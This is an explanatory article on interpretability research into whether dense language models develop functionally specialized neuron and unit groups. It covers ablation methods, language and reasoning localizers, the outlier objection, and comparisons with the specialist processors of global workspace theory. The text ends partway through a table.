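# Functional specialization that emerges inside dense language models, and whether it amounts to separate unconscious processors

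## Dense language models and the specialist processors of global workspace theory

A system is functionally specialized when some of its parts matter more for one kind of task than for another. In the human brain, for example, damage to one area can take away the ability to recognize faces without affecting speech. Dense language models are neural networks that predict text, and they use all their parameters to process every piece of it. They are not designed with specialized areas, but training makes some of their components far more important for one kind of task than for others. Researchers have used methods from brain science to find these components.

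Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, assumes that the mind has many specialists that work unconsciously and in parallel. Whether the groups researchers find inside language models are such specialists depends on how the models compute and on what the theory counts as a specialist.

### One token through a transformer block

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks that have the same layout but different parameters.

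In the text "The keys to the cabinet", the last token's vector holds little beyond the identity of the word "cabinet" at the first layer. By the last layer, the model has to predict the next word from the vector at that position, and "are" should be more likely than "is" because the subject is "keys". Information about "keys" therefore has to reach this position before then, and attention is the part of the block that moves it. The attention layer computes a score for the current position and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average vectors computed from those positions. If "keys" gets a high weight, information about "keys" reaches the position of "cabinet", where the block adds the result to the existing vector.

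The feed-forward layer then processes each position without access to the others. It uses the position's updated vector to compute a new one of the same length. The block adds the two vectors and passes the sum to the next block.

Because the blocks only add to the vector at each position, that vector is a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it, so a layer can use what another layer added twenty blocks earlier. After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

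### Neurons, units and experts

Leaving aside a step that rescales the input, the feed-forward layer computes a sum:

FFN(x) = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₘvₘ, where hᵢ = f(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here x is the vector from the residual stream, wᵢ is a list of learned input weights, bᵢ is a learned constant, and f is a simple nonlinear function. One classic choice of f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The activation of neuron i, hᵢ, is a single number that is large when x matches the pattern in wᵢ. The neuron adds the learned vector vᵢ to the stream in proportion to this activation, so each neuron is one term of the sum. Many recent models multiply each activation by a second weighted sum of the inputs, but the layer's output is still a sum over neurons.

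A unit is one coordinate of a block's output vector, which is the residual stream at that depth. Llama 2 7B, a dense model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 blocks, a stream of 4,096 coordinates and 11,008 neurons in each feed-forward layer, for a total of 131,072 units and 352,256 neurons. Setting a unit to zero erases one coordinate of the running total, including everything that all the layers so far have added there, while setting a neuron to zero removes only one contribution from one layer. Papers on specialization sometimes use "neuron" for both.

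A dense model uses all these parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward layers, called experts, where a dense model has one, and a small learned router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, from Mistral AI, has eight experts in each block and uses two of them per token. Such a model has separate parts by design, though its experts don't necessarily have functions a person could name. Neurons in a dense model can still be inactive for a given token. With the classic choice of f, a neuron whose weighted sum is negative contributes zero, although the model still performs the multiplication.

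### Ablation and double dissociation

A neuron may be active on an input without being necessary for the model's performance on it. Researchers usually test necessity by ablation, which means removing the contribution of chosen neurons or units and measuring how far performance drops. To remove a contribution, the experimenter has to replace its value with another and decide what that value should be.

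Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. This is simple, but if the activation is near 6 on almost all text, setting it to 0 gives the later layers a vector unlike any that occurred in training, and performance may collapse for that reason alone. Mean ablation substitutes the neuron's average activation over a collection of texts, which keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between inputs. A third method copies in the neuron's activation on another input, such as "The key to the cabinets". That value is realistic, but it carries information from the other input, so the result depends on which input the experimenter chose. Careful researchers also ablate an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison, since removing any neurons may do some harm.

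Two such experiments show a double dissociation when damage to part A harms task 1 more than task 2 and damage to part B does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have long used this pattern in patients with brain damage to argue that two abilities depend on different systems.

### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory began with a mismatch that the psychologist Bernard Baars described in *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988). The brain has billions of neurons working simultaneously, yet a person can hold only about seven unrelated items in mind with rehearsal, and three or four without. Baars reviewed experiments suggesting that the brain also processes information a person is not attending to. People who repeat aloud the speech in one ear can report very little of what they hear in the other. But when they heard a sentence such as "They were standing near the bank", the word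 "river" in the ignored ear made them more likely to interpret "bank" as a riverbank, and "money" made them more likely to interpret it as a financial bank. Their brains had evidently worked out the meaning of a word they were not conscious of hearing.

Baars concluded that consciousness filters information when it is distributed, not when it is taken in. He compared the nervous system to a society with a television station that analyses everything from the wire services and its own correspondents but broadcasts only a small part of it to the whole society. The phrase "global workspace" came from artificial intelligence, where, according to *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, it meant a short-lived memory that many specialized programs use to solve a problem together.

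Ten years later, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, with Kerszberg and Changeux, turned the idea into a model made of neurons in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998). They distinguished two computational spaces in the brain. One is a set of specialized processors that work in parallel, each with mostly local connections. The other is the workspace, a population of neurons with long-range connections, spread over many areas, which can hold only one representation at a time. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) said that at any moment a single coalition of processors sends its output to the workspace, which broadcasts it to all the other processors.

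The 1998 paper included a small simulation of the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. Its specialist processors were four units for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken responses, with direct connections from words and colours to responses. These processors could read the word without the workspace, because the connections from words were stronger than those from colours. When the task was to name the ink, the network at first kept reading the word. Negative feedback then set off changing patterns of activity among the workspace neurons, and after roughly 30 trials of search the network settled on a pattern that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units.

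### Marks of a specialist processor

Baars defined a processor as a "relatively unitary, organized set of processes" that together serve a particular function. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) used "module" for much the same thing. Drawing on cognitive psychology, they described a module as specific to one domain, automatic, and encapsulated, meaning that its workings are largely closed to information from elsewhere. These two texts and their successors provide five marks of a processor.

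- The processor has a specialized function. All the texts state this, and none of them sets a size. Baars allowed the language processor to contain a syntax processor, which in some models contains one for noun phrases, which in turn may contain one for the word "the".

- It is separable from the others. The texts state this too, but as a matter of degree: Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, write of "relatively autonomous" modules. Part of Baars's evidence came from slips, such as that of the office worker who picked up a ringing phone and bellowed "Come in" at it. One coherent piece of behaviour had landed in the wrong place, which suggests that it was a piece to begin with.

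- It operates in parallel with the others. This is explicit, with a proviso from Dehaene and Naccache: unconscious processes can run side by side as long as they do not make contradictory demands on the same module.

- It exchanges information with the others mainly through the workspace. This mark is an inference, and the weakest of the five. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do contrast the theory with a pairwise architecture, in which modules communicate directly. But Baars thought that syntactic processing must be able to draw on meaning when it meets an ambiguous phrase like "old men and women", and in the Stroop simulation the word units drove the responses with no help from the workspace. The texts support a narrower claim, that modules with no ready-made link between them can get at each other's contents through the workspace.

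- It can run without conscious access. All the texts agree on this. Baars wrote that processors "operate largely unconsciously", and Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, described specialized networks that "are not conscious by themselves". It is an ability and not a permanent condition, because for Dehaene and Naccache the same process may contribute to consciousness at one time and not at another, depending on whether attention amplifies it.

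A specialist processor can be separable without occupying a separate place. Baars noted that most functions lack discrete boundaries and may spread widely through the cortex, and Dehaene and Naccache left open whether each psychological module matches one neural circuit. A specialist inside a language model would not have to be a localized cluster of neurons either. Using ablation to test for separability in such a model requires a further inference, but a natural one, since Dehaene and Naccache list dissociations in patients among the methods that reveal specialized subsystems.

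Other properties of the theory's unconscious sub-processors fit dense models less well. James Newman, of the Colorado Neurological Institute, lists high efficiency among these properties. It has no obvious counterpart in a dense transformer, which uses about the same amount of computation on a token whether the task is easy or hard.

### What "unconscious" means

The word "unconscious" has two meanings. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is conscious in the access sense when many processors can use it, including those for working memory, verbal report and movement. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. Mashour and colleagues mean access consciousness unless they specify otherwise. In that sense, processing is unconscious when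 its results are not available for report and flexible use.

Two cases that Dehaene and Naccache discussed in 2001 illustrate this. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing objects in part of their visual field but can point to them well above chance when made to try. They never start such an action on their own. In the second case, a variant of the Stroop task, the word GREEN or RED appeared just before a coloured target and named the wrong colour on 75 percent of trials. Participants who could consciously see the word used this pattern to expect the other colour, and became faster on the mismatched trials. When a mask hid the word, it still affected their responses in the usual automatic way, but they could not exploit the pattern.

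Unconscious processing in this sense can be complex and involve several stages. Dehaene and Naccache also described an experiment in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five. People answered faster the closer that number was to a hidden one shown just beforehand, and brain imaging showed that the hidden number had already set off activity in the motor cortex. A chain of specialists, from perception through meaning to the preparation of a hand movement, had run without conscious access.

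None of this settles whether the specialists have any experience of their own. As the philosopher Jonathan Birch observes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, one can take the theory as an account of cognitive access alone, or also as an account of phenomenal consciousness, in which case processing outside the workspace involves no experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take it the second way, and so does *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?*, which rules out phenomenal consciousness of any kind in the specialized subsystems. Evidence about report and flexible use cannot establish these additional claims about experience. Calling a group of neurons in a language model unconscious, in the functional sense, is a claim about where its results can go and leaves open whether it has subjective experience.

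### Parts that nobody designed

Dehaene and colleagues wired the processors of their Stroop simulation by hand, with word units, colour units and workspace neurons as separate assemblies. Engineers don't wire specialist processors into a dense language model this way. Before training, the neurons in a feed-forward layer have random weights, and none has a function that the others lack. Their order within the layer is also arbitrary, because the layer sums their contributions.

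The design also lacks a workspace. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) reported that several people had observed that standard language models do not seem to have one. By June 2026, researchers at Anthropic had found in the company's model Claude what they proposed as a workspace, a sparse set of word-linked directions called the J-space. Commenting on that study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) stressed that the original architecture contains no division between encapsulated modules and a workspace; the division appears with training.

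Any specialist processors in a dense model must also have come from training. Has training produced them, or has it only made some neurons more active, or more useful, on some inputs than on others?

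## Language-selective units found with a neuroscience localizer

Neuroscientists commonly find the parts of a brain that deal with language by comparing its responses to two sets of stimuli that differ in one respect. This method requires no theory of how those parts work. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models, using the same sentences as the brain studies. Other researchers have since extended the method to reasoning, social inference and single rules of grammar, while critics have argued that the paper's main result may have nothing to do with language.

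### The language network in the human brain

The localizer that Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in 2010 compares the brain's responses to sentences and to lists of non-words. A person reads both in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a stand-in for neural activity. Non-words such as "momp" look much like words, but a list of them has no meaning or grammar. The researchers then pick out the places in that person's brain that respond more strongly to the sentences. They repeat this for each person because they define the language network by what it responds to rather than by its location.

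Most of these areas are in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. They respond weakly to non-words and more strongly to language than to music or arithmetic. The causal evidence comes from people with damage confined to these areas, who lose much of their language but can largely still calculate, reason and work out what someone else believes.

Some neuroscientists don't accept this account. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) note in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some critics think it relies too heavily on brain scans, and others doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use at all.

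### The same contrast in a language model

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models, each with at most 13 billion parameters, the stimuli from a neuroscience language localizer. These were 240 sentences of 12 words, such as "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Tokenizers break non-words into several tokens, so the researchers cut every stimulus to at most 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. They then recorded the output of every transformer block at the last token.

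This gave them 480 numbers for each unit, half from sentences and half from non-words. They compared the magnitudes of these numbers with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average magnitudes on sentences and on non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the corresponding standard deviations. For a unit that averages 0.9 on sentences and 0.5 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on both, the difference is 0.4, the denominator is about 0.037, and t is about 11. If the standard deviations were four times as large, the same difference would give a t below 3, because the unit's responses to the two conditions would overlap much more.

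The researchers ranked all of a model's units by t and kept the top 1 percent as its "language network". Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks of 4,096 units, so 1 percent, rounded down, is 1,310 units.

The localizer always selects the top 1 percent of units in a ranking, so it would return 1,310 units even from a model with no specialization for language. Finding them therefore proves little. Evidence of specialization has to come from the effects of removing the units and from their responses to material that wasn't used to select them.

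### Removing the selected units

AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the language ablations on 10 of the 18 models and used the other eight only in later experiments on reasoning and social inference. In the ablations, they set the most selective 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 percent of units to zero. They compared the damage with that from zeroing the same number of units drawn at random from the rest, repeating the random draw three times.

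They measured the damage on three collections of tests. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar. BLiMP consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them ungrammatical, and a model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. GLUE tests broader language understanding, including identifying sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

At the smallest share tested, 0.125 percent of units, removing language-selective units had an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. These effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 counts as large. Individual models differed widely from the average. The table gives the mean score over the three collections, in percent, for five of the ten models.

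| Model | Intact | Language units, 0.125% | Random units, 0.125% | Language units, 1% | Random units, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 69.5 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.4 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.7 | 45.1 | 74.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 55.9 | 76.1 |

Removing 46 units was enough to severely impair Gemma 2B's grammar. Removing 163 units from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by less than two points, and serious damage appeared only when 1 percent of its units were removed. With the same percentage removed, Llama 2 7B scored 56 percent on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark where guessing gives 50 percent.

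The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top 1 percent of language units, Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" and Llama 3.1 8B produced "of An O of An O of". Random ablation did not change the continuation in four of the five models shown, while Gemma 2B wrote that the fox jumped over a lazy lamb.

This kind of damage is hard to interpret. A patient who loses grammar still makes recognizable attempts at speech, but these models stopped producing language at all. That could be because the units held the models' knowledge of language, or only because the models cannot run without them. The GLUE results mildly favour the first explanation because the damage was uneven. Judgements of grammatical acceptability and sentiment suffered much more than two of the inference tasks, which AlKhamissi and colleagues think may rely on other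 units.

### Scrambled sentences and brain recordings

The researchers next tested the units on four kinds of new stimuli, again borrowed from neuroscience: ordinary sentences; scrambled lists of real words, which keep the vocabulary but not the grammar; "Jabberwocky" sentences, which put made-up content words in a grammatical frame, as in "after the bonter melivered the perlen"; and scrambled lists of non-words.

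In the human language network, sentences evoke the strongest response and non-word lists the weakest, with word lists and Jabberwocky in between. The models' language-selective units showed a similar pattern on average, and randomly chosen units did not. The researchers had selected the units for responding more to sentences than to non-words, so the difference between those two conditions shows only that the selection generalizes to new examples. The intermediate responses to word lists and Jabberwocky are more informative, because the selection did not require the units to respond to words without grammar or to grammar without real words.

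Training text is full of sentences and contains almost no strings like "frot mogs elibonce", so units that pass the localizer might simply respond more to ordinary input than to strange input. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the units also responded less to arithmetic equations and C++ code, neither of which is gibberish, than to sentences.

They also tested whether the units could predict activity in human brains. They fitted a linear regression from a model's units to the response of the human language network, recorded while people read sentences, and measured the correlation on held-out data. One set of recordings came from five people who each read 1,000 short sentences, and the other came from 15 people who read passages on a range of topics.

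Language-selective units predicted brain responses better than random units did, but only when few units were used. The advantage was statistically significant up to 0.0625 percent of units on the passages (81 units in Llama 2 7B) and up to 0.25 percent on the single sentences (327 units). At 1 percent, random units did about as well on both. The information that tracks human responses to sentences is therefore more concentrated in the language-selective units, but more than a thousand randomly chosen coordinates from the stream contain about as much of it as the "language network" does.

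### Localizers for reasoning and for other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers to test whether language models have specialized units for abilities besides language. The first targets the Multiple Demand network, a set of human brain regions that become more active as almost any task gets harder. It contrasts 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. The second targets the Theory of Mind network, which people use to reason about what others think. It contrasts ten stories in which someone holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text gives outdated information. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of a representation that no longer matches the world, but only the false-belief stories require reasoning about what someone thinks.

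This time the results differed from model to model. The researchers removed the top 1 percent of units for each localizer from ten instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests. On multiple-choice mathematics, three of the ten showed the expected pattern, with larger losses on harder questions. Phi-3.5-mini, for instance, fell from 40 to 32 percent correct, while removing random units left it at 42. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar drop, from 49 to 40 percent, but removing random units lowered it to 39.

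The Theory of Mind results were stranger. In Mistral 7B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 79 to 64 percent, while removing random units lowered it only to 70. In Phi-3.5-mini, both kinds of ablation lowered accuracy from 51 to 18 percent, while accuracy on true-belief questions rose above 95. A model that always answered with the object's real location would show this pattern, so the ablations may have caused Phi to answer that way. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell from 82 to 77 percent after the Theory of Mind units were removed and to 47 after random units were removed.

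*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test by a team that included two members of the original one. It used the same two contrasts on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers drew random units 15 times per model and added another control, the units that were least active for the task. Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than removing the control units on any of six benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones.

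They also compared the effects of removing the units that each localizer found. If the Theory of Mind units were specialized, removing them should hurt performance on Theory of Mind questions more than removing the arithmetic units does. On all three sets of these questions, removing the arithmetic units hurt performance more.

These failures are stronger evidence against the localizer than against specialization itself. With only ten stories per condition and a t-test on more than a hundred thousand units, some units will rank highly by chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues had already noticed that their Theory of Mind units, unlike the language units, were scattered across the layers, and suspected that the small stimulus set was the cause.

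Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested that suspicion. They generated 1,400 new stimuli covering false beliefs, economic games, moral intentions and irony, and ablated the resulting units in 20 models. Averaged over models and localizers, removing Theory of Mind units lowered Theory of Mind scores by 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than the drop from removing the least active units, so most of the harm had little to do with what the localizer had selected. The same ablations affected the understanding of implied meaning about as much. In an exploratory test, they also affected entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is in which box. Better stimuli therefore produce a small causal effect that is not limited to reasoning about minds.

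A response can also be statistically significant but very weak. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) examined a model whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond similarly. The model's Theory of Mind units responded differently to false-belief and false-photograph questions (p < 0.001), but the responses differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations.

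AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge a further obstacle to finding separate systems this way. In people, damage to the language network leaves reasoning largely intact, and a patient who has lost grammar can still do sums on paper or point to an answer. The researchers write that removing a model's language units leaves it unable to understand its input, and so unable to perform any task posed in words. Because a text-only model can receive tasks only in words, its failure at a reasoning task after such an ablation does not show whether its capacity to reason has survived. They suggest trying models that also take images or sound.

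### Units for grammatical agreement

The localizer has worked better on a smaller scale, for individual grammatical phenomena. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, instead of sentences with non-words. For each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, it used 1,000 sentence pairs to find the 1 percent of units that responded most strongly to this contrast in each of seven models, which had 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

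They first checked that the selection was stable by splitting the pairs for each phenomenon in half and running the localizer on each half. The two resulting sets shared between 63 and 95 percent of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1 percent expected for two random sets of that size.

They then compared the phenomena with one another. Three categories stood out, all of them kinds of agreement, in which the form of one word depends on another:

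- Determiner and noun, as in "these men": the phenomena within this category shared 69 percent of their units on average.
- Subject and verb, as in "the keys are": 40 percent.
- Anaphor and antecedent, as in "the girl saw herself": 23 percent.

Phenomena from two different kinds of agreement also shared 15 to 23 percent of their units, while an agreement phenomenon and a non-agreement phenomenon shared 6 to 8 percent. Russian and Chinese showed a similar tendency, though not for every type of agreement.

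Phenomena in most other categories from linguistic theory did not overlap in this way. Phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, shared hardly any units with each other, although each had a stable set of its own. No unit in any model belonged to the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena. In the human language network, by contrast, every part responds to both grammar and word meaning, according to Fedorenko. Hanna and colleagues traced circuits instead of selective units and also found little overlap between different grammatical tasks.

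When Kryvosheieva and colleagues swapped nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences, changing the meaning but not the grammar, 13 percent of the units that responded were also agreement units. That is only slightly below the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, 15 percent, so some of the shared units probably respond to more than grammar.

The causal evidence is also uneven across models. Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop was 21 points in Gemma but less than one in DeepSeek. The researchers did not remove the shared agreement units on their own to see whether all kinds of agreement failed together. The overlap therefore shows that the same units respond to several kinds of agreement, but not whether the model needs those units for all of them.

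### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues offer a different explanation for the original ablation results. Language models contain a few outlier units, with magnitudes up to 20 times those of other units in the same layer. A method that selects units by differences in activation is likely to pick them up. Models depend on these units so heavily that storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. If the localizer selected such units and AlKhamissi and colleagues set them to zero, the models' performance would have collapsed whether or not they had a language network.

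An outlier unit is selected only if it responds differently to sentences and non-words, and does so reliably. Large values alone are not enough, because Welch's t-test divides by the spread of a unit's values, and multiplying them all by 20 leaves t unchanged.

Outlier coordinates may also distinguish sentences from strings of non-words. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) examined last-layer coordinates that take extreme values on most inputs, and found that they serve a simple tendency to predict frequent words. Models offset this tendency when the context calls for a rarer word. A common word such as "the" is often a good guess after half a sentence but usually isn't after a string of non-words, so outlier coordinates might tell the two conditions apart without any deeper involvement in language.

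It is well documented that disabling a handful of components can make a whole model fail. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking four particular neurons together raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by five to six orders of magnitude. Masking only some of the four did mild damage.

Random controls do little to rule out this possibility. Any given unit has a 1 in 800 chance of appearing in a random 0.125 percent, so a random draw will nearly always miss the few units that matter most. One result in the tables of AlKhamissi and colleagues may show what happens when a draw includes such units. In Gemma 2B, removing a random 1 percent of units lowered the SyntaxGym score from 80 to 66 percent, averaged over three draws. If two of those draws were harmless, the third must have lowered the score to about 37 percent, which is as low as it fell when the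 model's 46 most language-selective units were removed.

Other results fit the objection less well. GPT-2 XL's score fell gradually, from 71 to 69, 65, 63 and 58 percent, as the researchers removed more language units. If the damage came from losing a few indispensable outliers, the score should have dropped suddenly. Removing the 163 most selective units from Llama 3.1 8B had little effect. Outliers may explain much of the damage in some models but little in others.

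Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the localizer selects outliers, meaning units with unusually large or variable activations, regardless of the stimuli. They took only grammatical sentences, arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, and ran the localizer separately on two halves of this data. If it selected outliers regardless of the stimuli, it should have picked the same ones both times. The two sets shared 1.03 percent of their units, almost exactly the 1 percent expected by chance, which rules out that explanation. Outliers could still be selected when sentences are compared with non-words, because that contrast is much cruder and outliers may really respond to it.

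Replacing each unit's activation with its own average would be a fairer test than setting it to zero, because an outlier would keep its usual large value. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their ablations with a mean, and accuracy fell by 7.9 points when they ablated the selected units and 5.8 when they ablated random ones. The gap was about two points, down from about six with zeros.

But the mean they describe is a single number, taken over all units in all layers. In five of the seven models, it was so close to zero that the two methods gave nearly identical results. An outlier set to this number loses its usual value just as it does under zero ablation, so the test doesn't answer the objection. Jamaa et al. and Tsvilodub et al. also used zeros. Repeating the original experiment with each unit set to its own average, or with the outliers left out of the ranking, would address the objection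 directly.

### Coordinates of a shared stream

Even if such an experiment favoured the language units, it would be unclear in what sense they are a part of the model. All of these studies select units from the output of transformer blocks, so the units are coordinates of the residual stream.

A coordinate of the residual stream only holds what the layers have computed. When a unit after block 20 responds strongly to sentences, the response shows where a result ended up, but any one or several of the 40 layers up to that point may have produced it.

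The count of units is misleading for the same reason. Coordinate 700 after block 20 and coordinate 700 after block 21 count as two units, although the second value is the first plus what block 21 added. The 1,310 language units of Llama 2 7B could in principle be 1,310 different coordinates, or about 41 coordinates each selected in all 32 blocks.

Zeroing a unit therefore also erases any information unrelated to language that the coordinate held, and later blocks must work without it. This makes the concession by AlKhamissi and colleagues easier to understand. Even a quite separate mechanism for arithmetic would have to take its input from the same stream, so removing coordinates from the stream could disable the mechanism without altering the mechanism itself. Surgery that removes a piece of cortex takes out neurons that did some of the processing, whereas zeroing a coordinate leaves every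 layer of the model in place but corrupts what the layers pass to one another.

If a dense model has anything like specialist processors, they would exchange results through the residual stream, so a set of the stream's coordinates is a poor candidate for being one of them. Information also doesn't have to line up with single coordinates. Kryvosheieva and colleagues list this among the limits of their study, since a unit-by-unit search could miss structure spread across many coordinates.

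In an additional analysis, they ran the localizer on the output of each attention and feed-forward layer before the block adds it to the residual stream. Grammatical agreement mostly involved feed-forward outputs. Phenomena that link distant words, such as a question word and the gap it fills later in the sentence, mostly involved attention. This at least identifies the kind of layer a response comes from.

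The neurons inside a feed-forward layer are better candidates for parts, because an experimenter can remove one neuron's contribution and leave the others intact. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) selects among these neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answers rather than by how strongly they respond.

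## Separate neuron groups for language and for kinds of reasoning

Two kinds of task are separable in a model if the neurons that matter most for each are mostly different. Selectivity doesn't guarantee this, because a neuron that responds more to sentences than to non-words may be just as important for arithmetic. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to 46 tasks and found largely separate groups for language and for three kinds of reasoning. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits, which also include the connections between a model's components, and found a much weaker division.

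### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues based their task domains on four networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, including grammar and word meaning. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine concern the physical world, such as whether an object floats, and nine concern people, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Neuroscientists haven't used many of these exact tasks in brain-scanning studies, so matching a task to a brain network is partly an educated guess.

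Every problem has an original and an alternative version, which look alike but have different answers. One arithmetic problem changes from "132 - 129 =" to "130 - 129 =". In a social problem, "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", which changes the right answer from joyful to sad.

The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from four families. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved in both versions. They left out a task if the model solved fewer than 60 percent of its pairs, compared with the 25 percent it would solve by guessing.

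### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to replace its activation on the original problem with its activation on the alternative, and see how far the answer shifts. But the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, so this would take 1.3 million runs per problem. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, from one run on each version and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients during training. The score of neuron i is

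scoreᵢ = (hᵢ[original] − hᵢ[alternative]) × ∂L/∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation, and L is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the alternative. The derivative ∂L/∂hᵢ is the rate at which L changes with hᵢ.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on "The keys on the table" and 1 on "The key on the table", and its derivative is 0.02. Its score is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, so swapping in the lower activation should reduce the model's preference for "are" over "is" by about 0.06. Another neuron with the same activations but a derivative of zero would score zero, because it distinguishes "keys" from "key" without affecting the choice of verb.

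Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the problems in a task, then selected the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of the model's neurons. This came to 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest. Only neurons that supported the correct answer could qualify.

The formula assumes that L changes in proportion to the activation. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that the derivative may be almost zero at the original activation even though a larger change would alter the answer. They therefore average the derivative over several inputs between the two versions. Han and colleagues used the simpler formula, so they may have missed some important neurons.

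They also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer. A neuron that recognizes a plural at "keys" but is inactive at the last token, "table", gets no score. The selection may therefore favour neurons that turn a result into an answer over neurons that help work out the result earlier in the text.

### Overlap between tasks

To compare two tasks, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If two sets of 1,000 neurons share s neurons, they contain 2,000 − s different neurons between them, so

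J = s / (2,000 − s), which gives s = 2,000J / (1 + J)

The average Jaccard index was 12.9 percent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. With sets of 1,000 neurons, that is about 229 shared neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. These values are raw, since Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps for a diagram but not for their statistics.

Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a million would share one neuron on average, so even the lower figure is far above chance. The domains are therefore only relatively separate.

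The grouping also appeared when the researchers ignored the domain labels and let a clustering algorithm sort the tasks into four groups by their overlaps. These groups matched the four domains well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 means identical groupings, and random groupings score about 0). All six models showed the difference between same-domain and cross-domain overlap.

The important neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, so the groups don't occupy different regions of the model. Only the language tasks also have many important neurons in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that the early layers parse the text and that reasoning then works on the result.

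### Replacing the neurons' activations

The researchers tested the selected neurons by changing their values. Suppose they selected neurons for subject-verb agreement and want to test them on determiner-noun agreement, as in "these men". They give the model an original determiner-noun problem, but set the selected neurons to the values they had on that problem's alternative version. If determiner-noun agreement also relies on these neurons, the model should make more mistakes.

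Across all 2,070 combinations of two different tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the figures for each domain. Its last column shows the drop in accuracy on other domains' tasks after an intervention on the listed domain's neurons.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
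|---|---|---|---|---|---|
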